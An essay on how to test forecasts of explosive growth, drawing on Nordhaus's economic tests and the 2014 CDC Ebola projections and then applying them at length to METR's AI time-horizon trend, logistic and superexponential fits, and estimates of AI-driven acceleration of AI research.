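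Some of the tests are less clear than they first seemed. When machines do nearly all the work in Nordhaus's model, output per machine rises as the machines improve, so the ratio of capital to output falls unless statisticians count a better machine as more capital. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates the tests monthly, leaves out the capital-output test for a similar reason. Runaway growth also may not require passing the elasticity test. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives runaway growth without assuming an elasticity above one between capital and labour. In its model, the data an economy generates make capital more productive until capital can replace labour task by task.

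The Stanford tracker combines three of Nordhaus's tests with measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for twelve indicators in all. Under rules set in advance, the researchers fit a model to each indicator's data up to 2019 and simulate what would have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010. An actual value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The tracker's overall verdict was no decisive evidence.

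Six of the twelve indicators reached the 80th percentile, when only two or three would be expected to by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But several indicators measure nearly the same thing, so many are more likely to be high together. The rule also counts an old trend as evidence if it simply continues. Capital's share counts as strong evidence because it has kept rising, although at its present pace it would take most of a century to reach Nordhaus's threshold.

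### What a missing early sign can show

A missing sign is evidence against an event only if the sign would probably have appeared by now. Davidson thinks Nordhaus's results make explosive growth by 2040 less likely but hardly change the probability that it happens between 2050 and 2100. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to explosive growth within 15 years, 20% to explosive growth later in the century, and 70% to neither. The forecaster thinks the chance of seeing no sign yet is 30% if explosive growth is less than 15 years away and 95% otherwise. Seeing no sign then lowers the chance of explosive growth within 15 years from 10% to about 3% and raises the chance of it later in the century from 20% to about 21%.

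How much warning there is of faster economic growth depends on which figures one tracks. Take a sector that makes up 1% of an economy and grows by 40% a year while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is 2.4%, which looks normal. If the sector could keep up its pace, total growth would pass 5% after seven years and 20% after fourteen. National statistics would give little warning, while the sector's own figures would have been unusual from the start. But most small sectors that grow this fast soon slow down, so tracking sectors gives earlier warnings and many more false ones. Davidson expects the variables Nordhaus used to give more warning than total output but less than figures on the economic value of machine learning, and he is unsure how many years any of them would give.

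People who accept the same test results can therefore still disagree about what will happen by 2100. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant took the tests to imply less than a 10% chance of a singularity before 2100. Another put the chance below 50% on economic arguments alone, and objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites both Nordhaus's estimate of a century or more and a 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu, which gives even odds of explosive growth by 2100. The tests cannot settle this disagreement because they mostly cover the next couple of decades.

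### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A test is harder to design when people react to the forecast. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected case numbers for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers*, they projected that without additional interventions or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. The higher figure was 14% of the two countries' combined population, according to KFF's *Measuring the Impact of Ebola*.

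Charles River Laboratories' *Sobering Ebola forecasts from the WHO, CDC* also describes the model's optimistic scenario. If about 70% of patients were in places that isolated them by late December, and burials were safe, the epidemic would be nearly over by the end of January. *MMWR* (2014), a blog post from the day the projections came out, reports that the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, warned that they rested on month-old data and that the worst case was unlikely.

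By 20 January the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases, so the projection of reported cases was 29 times too high. Critics thought the gap showed that the method was bad. Defenders replied that the projection was a warning, and that governments, aid workers and West Africans had acted to prevent what it described. We would expect a large gap under either explanation, so the total doesn't help us choose between them, but more detailed figures do. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares each country's projection with its reported cases on 27 December 2014.

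| Country | Projected | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The projection was too high for Liberia but too low for Sierra Leone, so the method does not always exaggerate. In Liberia, cases had almost stopped growing by the end of the year. Only about 0.2% of Liberians had been reported as infected, or 0.5% with the CDC's correction for underreporting, so the virus had not run out of people to infect. Something else must have reduced its spread, and the projection had explicitly assumed no such change.

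The model projected about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September. KFF's figures show 4,835 in the situation report of 22 September, and the World Health Organization's count was about 6,000 on 28 September. The projection was already about a third too high within days of its release, before people could have done much in response to it, which gives the critics some support. Either the fitted growth rate was too high or behaviour had begun to change in the month since the data were collected. The changed conditions explain most of the later gap in Liberia, but we cannot tell from the counts how much of that change the projection caused.

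Forecasters could excuse any failed forecast by saying that something changed, so they should say in advance what would count as a change and measure it. The CDC did this in its optimistic scenario, which depended on the share of patients in isolation, a number health workers can count. It also helps to score a forecast over a period too short for anyone to react, and to compare places that responded at different times.

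Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, as Moore's law did when chip companies planned around it. Interest rates, one of the indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker, have a related weakness. People who expect to be much richer soon tend to save less, which pushes rates up, so high rates may show only that investors believe in explosive growth. An earlier edition of the tracker rated interest rates neutral, and the July 2026 edition rates them as mild evidence.

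### How people spoil the test

When a predicted event doesn't happen on time, choosing a later date is reasonable only if the forecaster also becomes less confident. Suppose that in the earlier example a sceptic gives a 50% chance to a ceiling of 10 times today's value, 25% to a ceiling of 100 times, and 25% to exponential growth with no ceiling in sight. After two doublings, the reading falls exactly on the exponential. The probability of the lower ceiling drops to about 3%, and the other two rise to nearly half each. The sceptic's total probability for a ceiling therefore falls from 75% to 51%. Someone who instead moves all the confidence from the lower ceiling to the higher one ignores the test's evidence for exponential growth. People who keep postponing a predicted explosion without becoming less confident make the same mistake.

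Sceptics also tend to see the start of a slowdown in every dip. If someone takes four readings per doubling, each with 10% noise, about one reading in nine will be lower than the one before it, even if growth is steady. More than a quarter of the intervals between readings will show less than half the true growth. Dips cited by sceptics and sudden jumps cited by believers should count as evidence only if they are larger or last longer than noise would explain, by a rule that both sides accepted beforehand.

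Changing the measured quantity midway is harder to notice. The CDC's projection of 1.4 million cases included unreported ones, so comparing it with the 19,000 reported cases makes it look 74 times too high. Tests can change too. An earlier draft of Nordhaus's paper looked at the price of capital goods and the growth of wages, which he later replaced with tests of elasticity and hidden productivity. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four failures out of six in the earlier draft, and four of the six tests in the 2017 version were negative or ambiguous, so the change hardly affected Nordhaus's conclusion. When a measure has become useless, the forecaster should explain why and keep reporting the old series beside the new one for a while.

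### Bets and scored forecasts

To bet on a forecast, the two sides must first agree on a quantity, a date and a judge. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would not become more expensive over ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich expected a growing population to make them scarcer. All five became cheaper, and he paid Simon $576.07. But a bet on a noisy quantity gives only weak evidence about who was right. Metal prices swing widely, and according to later calculations, Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods since 1900.

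Scoring many forecasts reduces the role of luck. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they believe, and their scores over many questions show whose probabilities to trust. The method works less well for a single event decades away, since nobody can build up a record on it.

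Someone who bets on an economic explosion or a catastrophe may also have little use for the winnings afterwards. The doubter can instead pay at the start, and the believer can repay a larger sum if the result has not happened by the agreed date. Ignoring interest, a believer who gives the result a 28% chance breaks even on average by repaying $139 for every $100 received. A bet on an ordinary reading at the date when the curves first separate is usually simpler, because that date comes much sooner and both sides can still collect.

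## The steps applied to AI capability curves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the AI curve that forecasters extrapolate most often. It plots the time horizons of leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The longest horizon rose from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in November 2026. If it keeps growing at the latest reported rate, then by late 2029 models will succeed half the time, unaided, at tasks that take an expert twenty years.

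### What the time horizon measures

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. They timed experts on tasks in software and machine learning, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's readings for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 about a 13% chance on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon and an 87% chance on one a tenth as long.

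People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a computer can score nearly all of them. The people METR timed knew no more about the project than a new hire would.

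### What the latest doubling time implies

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (range 107 to 161). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again on 20 November. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

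The table starts from one 40-hour week in November 2026 and extends each doubling time, counting 50 weeks to a working year.

| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3 weeks | 35 weeks |
| 131 days | 6.9 weeks | 6.6 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 weeks | 20 years |

The choice of doubling time changes the one-year forecast by a factor of 3 and the three-year forecast by a factor of 29. The three figures come from different periods and different tasks, so the apparent steady acceleration across them may be misleading. The old tasks had given a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, so much of the drop to 131 days came from changing the test. For models released since 2024, METR's January figure was 89 days, or 2.9 months, which is shorter than the November figure.

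Errors in the horizons themselves matter much less for the dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis at the end of November, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that moves any forecast date by only about four months. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger experts, which could distort the doubling time too, but this possible bias hasn't been tested.

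The horizon estimates also assume that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops that assumption and estimates difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes turn out to be almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' horizons rose through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the doubling times measured for those years are probably too short. This can't explain the growth since then, because the best models' horizons have stayed above 30 minutes.

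Varying the data and then the equation shows that the extreme result holds under plausible changes to the data but depends on the equation, especially the assumption that the doubling time stays near 3.6 months for three years.

### The S-curve that put the midpoint in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 of METR's measurements, the latest for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows in absolute as well as percentage terms, fell on 6 June 2025. The paper concluded that AI capabilities might plateau soon.

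Ge and her colleagues measured each curve by its average squared error on the same readings. The logistic missed by about 5 minutes on a typical model and METR's exponential by about 18. But measuring error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the last few models. A curve could be wrong by a factor of 20 on an early model with a horizon of a few seconds, and its score would barely change. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the same weight to a given percentage error at every length, so the curve was not designed to minimise error in minutes. Ge and her colleagues acknowledge that the two fits optimise different things.

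The fit implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. METR's original readings near the curve's midpoint were 94 minutes for a model released in April 2025 and 109 minutes for one released in July. The midpoint is half the ceiling, so the ceiling must have been about three and a half hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling, with a reading of 4.8 hours on the same set of tasks, which METR published in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. The error range on that reading ran from under 2 hours to 21, so it did not refute the fit by itself. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did refute it, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a range whose low end, 5.3 hours, was still above the ceiling. By November the best models' reported horizon was about eleven times the ceiling.

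Ge and her colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their more elaborate model is a better argument for a slowdown. It treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because one component speeds up as another levels off, but growth ends once the last has levelled off. On this view, extrapolating METR's line means assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and her colleagues put the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Growth should therefore have been slowing noticeably by now, but the November readings show no sign of that.

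METR rejects logistic fits because early data cannot determine the ceiling, which is also why Verhulst's fit failed. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling is near. The exponential did better than this one S-curve, but that is little evidence about whether there is a ceiling at, say, tasks that take a person a working year.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

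Other forecasters think an exponential is too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. Its timelines forecast gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal objected that the form of this curve guarantees an infinite horizon within a fixed time. If the first doubling takes four months, the next 3.6 and the one after that 3.24, the whole infinite series takes 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months whatever its starting value. A model that starts with a horizon of one hour reaches a working year in 27 months. A model that starts at one second, 3,600 times lower, takes 36 months. An ordinary exponential with four-month doublings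 would need almost four extra years to make up the same difference. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on the assumed shrinkage in doubling times and hardly on how capable today's systems are. Titotal thought the forecast included little evidence for that shrinkage. He also found that the curve fitted METR's earlier readings poorly when he ran it backwards.

The authors accepted some of his criticisms and revised the model but defended the general shape of its curve. They argued that a system that can do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, so if such a system ever exists, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They also argued that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones do. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks takes many.

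Their argument makes a superexponential curve plausible, but the 10% figure does not follow from it. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the curve would reach infinity after 80 months instead of 40. Fithian's results also do not support the idea that each doubling of task length is an easier step than the last, at least over the lengths tested so far. Above half an hour, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time humans take, so each doubling adds about the same amount of difficulty.

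The next table shows how long it would take to tell the two curves apart. Both start at one week and take 3.6 months to double the first time. On the superexponential curve, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from November 2026 | Exponential | Superexponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 18 | 32 weeks | 96 weeks |
| 24 | 102 weeks | about 1,400 weeks |
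| 36 | 1,024 weeks | infinite |

The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it. With estimates this imprecise, one more year of data can't distinguish between the curves, and eighteen months may be barely enough. An earlier answer requires examining what drives the growth.

### How far AI is speeding up AI research

Superexponential growth needs a cause that gets stronger as the horizon rises. The obvious candidate is AI systems doing some of the research that produces better AI systems, a feedback loop that could also drive explosive economic growth. Until recently, outsiders had little way to tell whether this loop was operating.

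Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

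That range covers only one way of doing the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on METR's central figures AI makes progress at Anthropic roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. On the estimate that includes other companies, the same calculation gives 1.3.

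Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR may well know more than it could publish, but an outsider should give the estimate less weight than if the evidence had been published with it.

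The horizons of public models do not show the acceleration. In January, METR put the doubling time for the period since 2024 at 89 days. If progress had doubled its pace since October 2025, one might expect the doubling time to have fallen to about 45 days, but the latest figure is about 110. This does not contradict the acceleration, because the tasks have changed and the index need not move in step with the horizon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop in its full form), Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump in 2026 with no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. The case for acceleration therefore rests largely on models that only Anthropic and METR have been able to examine.

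Even a true doubling of the pace could just mean a faster exponential. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to raise the pace again. METR's estimate suggests that this has happened once, which no one could have said a year ago. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

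They reached these dates in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress in *research taste* (a model's judgement about which experiments are worth running) gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, which includes the feedback loop, gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

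The February date is the least convincing of these. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at under 4%. Observing something to which the model gave such a low probability is evidence that something in the model is wrong. Keeping only the few fast histories that match the observation does not fix the model, and those histories may match for the wrong reasons. The group acknowledges the problem and considers several explanations for the miss in its post, without settling on one. When the group also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. The simpler extrapolations don't have this defect, but they extend short series, and one of them relies on people's impressions of their own productivity.

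### Where the horizon could stop

The definition of the horizon sets no ceiling, and Ord pointed out that it could be infinite, so the headroom has to be worked out for whatever drives the growth. Ge and her colleagues think that the cost of data and computing power had already made base models level off. METR found no sign of a comparable limit on the whole process at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes that its analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. The published finding covers about a year, or three doublings, while the forecast of twenty working years requires ten doublings.

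The test will probably stop measuring growth reliably before the growth stops. METR had usable human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January test, and it estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but timing an expert on a ten-week task means paying that person for ten weeks, and nobody is going to time a task that takes twenty years. If the exponential continues, its later values will depend more and more on guesses about how long people would have taken, so the reported trend will probably become less reliable at about the time its values become most extreme.

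### Benchmarks and real work

A trend can be sound and still measure something other than what people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with how agents perform on the work that employees at OpenAI and Google give them, using 80% success instead of 50%. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure inside Google, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he uses the same model for the benchmark and workplace figures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

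The OpenAI figures come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

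At 50% success, then, the horizon on real research work at OpenAI is probably two or three hours. That is about a fifteenth of the working week in METR's latest readings, a large gap but much smaller than Naam's factor of 133. Part of the difference comes from Naam's choice of the 80% horizon, which is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If a model's success falls with task length as GPT-5's does, and 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible as stated, its 50% horizon drops by about a third and its 80% horizon drops to less than a fifth of what it was. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument, but nobody can say how much of his gap they explain without knowing how common they are.

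The rest of the gap is real, and METR has given reasons to expect it. METR says its human times probably overstate how long a professional who knows the project would need, so an hour on its scale is less than an hour of an employee's time. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* had made a similar complaint about the original test, in which no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks.

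The gap's effect on the forecast depends on whether it is growing. If the horizon on real work also doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 133 puts it 25 months behind the benchmark, and a factor of 15 puts it 14 months behind. The extreme result would then be delayed but not prevented. METR's follow-up work on other kinds of task suggests this may be the case, since it found similar exponential trends from very different starting levels. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

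Naam argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If that continued for another year or two, it would be the best evidence so far against extending METR's curve to ordinary work. But four months is little more than one doubling time, and the tasks changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says staff were giving agents increasingly complex work. If people respond to better agents by handing over harder jobs, the measured success rate can stay flat while the agents improve. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to rerun a fixed sample of real tasks on each new model.

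The September post also says that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be true even with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because many of the tasks employees hand over are not well defined.

METR's November update includes work that no computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year ago.

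The difference probably arises because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well when a program can check them. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward, because its results may take months to appear. The exponential therefore describes checkable work, and there is no comparable curve for judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that require judgement to remain difficult to establish. The lack of such a curve weakens the forecast of a fully automated researcher far more than the forecast of longer software tasks, because choosing what to work on is a large part of research and, according to OpenAI, people still do it.

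### How forecasts of the horizon have fared

The time horizon was first published as a measure only twenty months ago, but people have made enough dated forecasts with it to start a record. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the best model then had a horizon of about five hours and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by December. She forecast above the trend because growth seemed to have sped up. In early March she wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By November the best models had reached about 40 hours, the top of her range.

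A small back-test shows what a simple rule would have predicted. Each row starts from METR's 320-minute reading for Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and extends it by 361 days, to the date of the November 2026 update, using one of the doubling times METR gave in January.

| Trend extended | Forecast for 20 November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Since 2019 (196 days) | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 (131 days) | 36 hours |
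| Since 2024 (89 days) | about 90 hours |
| Reported | about 40 hours |

The trend since 2023 predicted growth very well. The full-history trend was too slow because it included years of slower growth, and the trend over the shortest period was too fast, probably because it relied on few models and part of the easy stretch that Fithian found. One good year for one of three candidate trends is weak evidence, and the November reading comes from a new set of tasks. Still, Cotra erred by staying close to the seven-year average when newer data showed faster growth.

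People who expected an explosion have also been wrong. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked back on the arguments for very fast progress that year and recalled that horizons of eight hours had seemed possible by then (ryan_greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). GPT-5 had just come out with a horizon of a little over two hours. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than before, but there had been no very large jump. A commenter in the thread where tdo had posted GPT-5's readings pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* would reach four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes. December's best model still fell short of the line, since its horizon was about five hours at 50% success and horizons at 80% are several times shorter.

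In 2026 forecasts instead underestimated progress. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz reports, and the AI Futures Project's model had assigned almost no probability to the figure that METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues now put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast fifteen months earlier. Someone who changed their view completely after each of these surprises would have been wrong twice. Over this short period, the plain exponential with a recent doubling time has been more accurate than the logistic, the superexponential and the long-run average, which fits the older finding that simple extrapolations do well over short periods.

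Whether the extrapolation is short depends on whether one counts years or doublings. Three years is short compared with a trend that began in 2019, but the growth from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to a working week in November 2026 amounts to only 9.4 doublings. The forecast for late 2027 requires another 3.3, about a third of that record, while the forecast for late 2029 requires ten, more than all the growth since GPT-4. Von Foerster, too, counted years instead of doublings. A horizon of several weeks on checkable software tasks by the end of 2027 is therefore an ordinary extrapolation, and a forecaster who expects much less should be able to name the cause. A horizon of twenty years of unaided work by 2029 would need the research loop to sustain the pace for far longer than anyone has yet observed, and METR would have no way to measure it.
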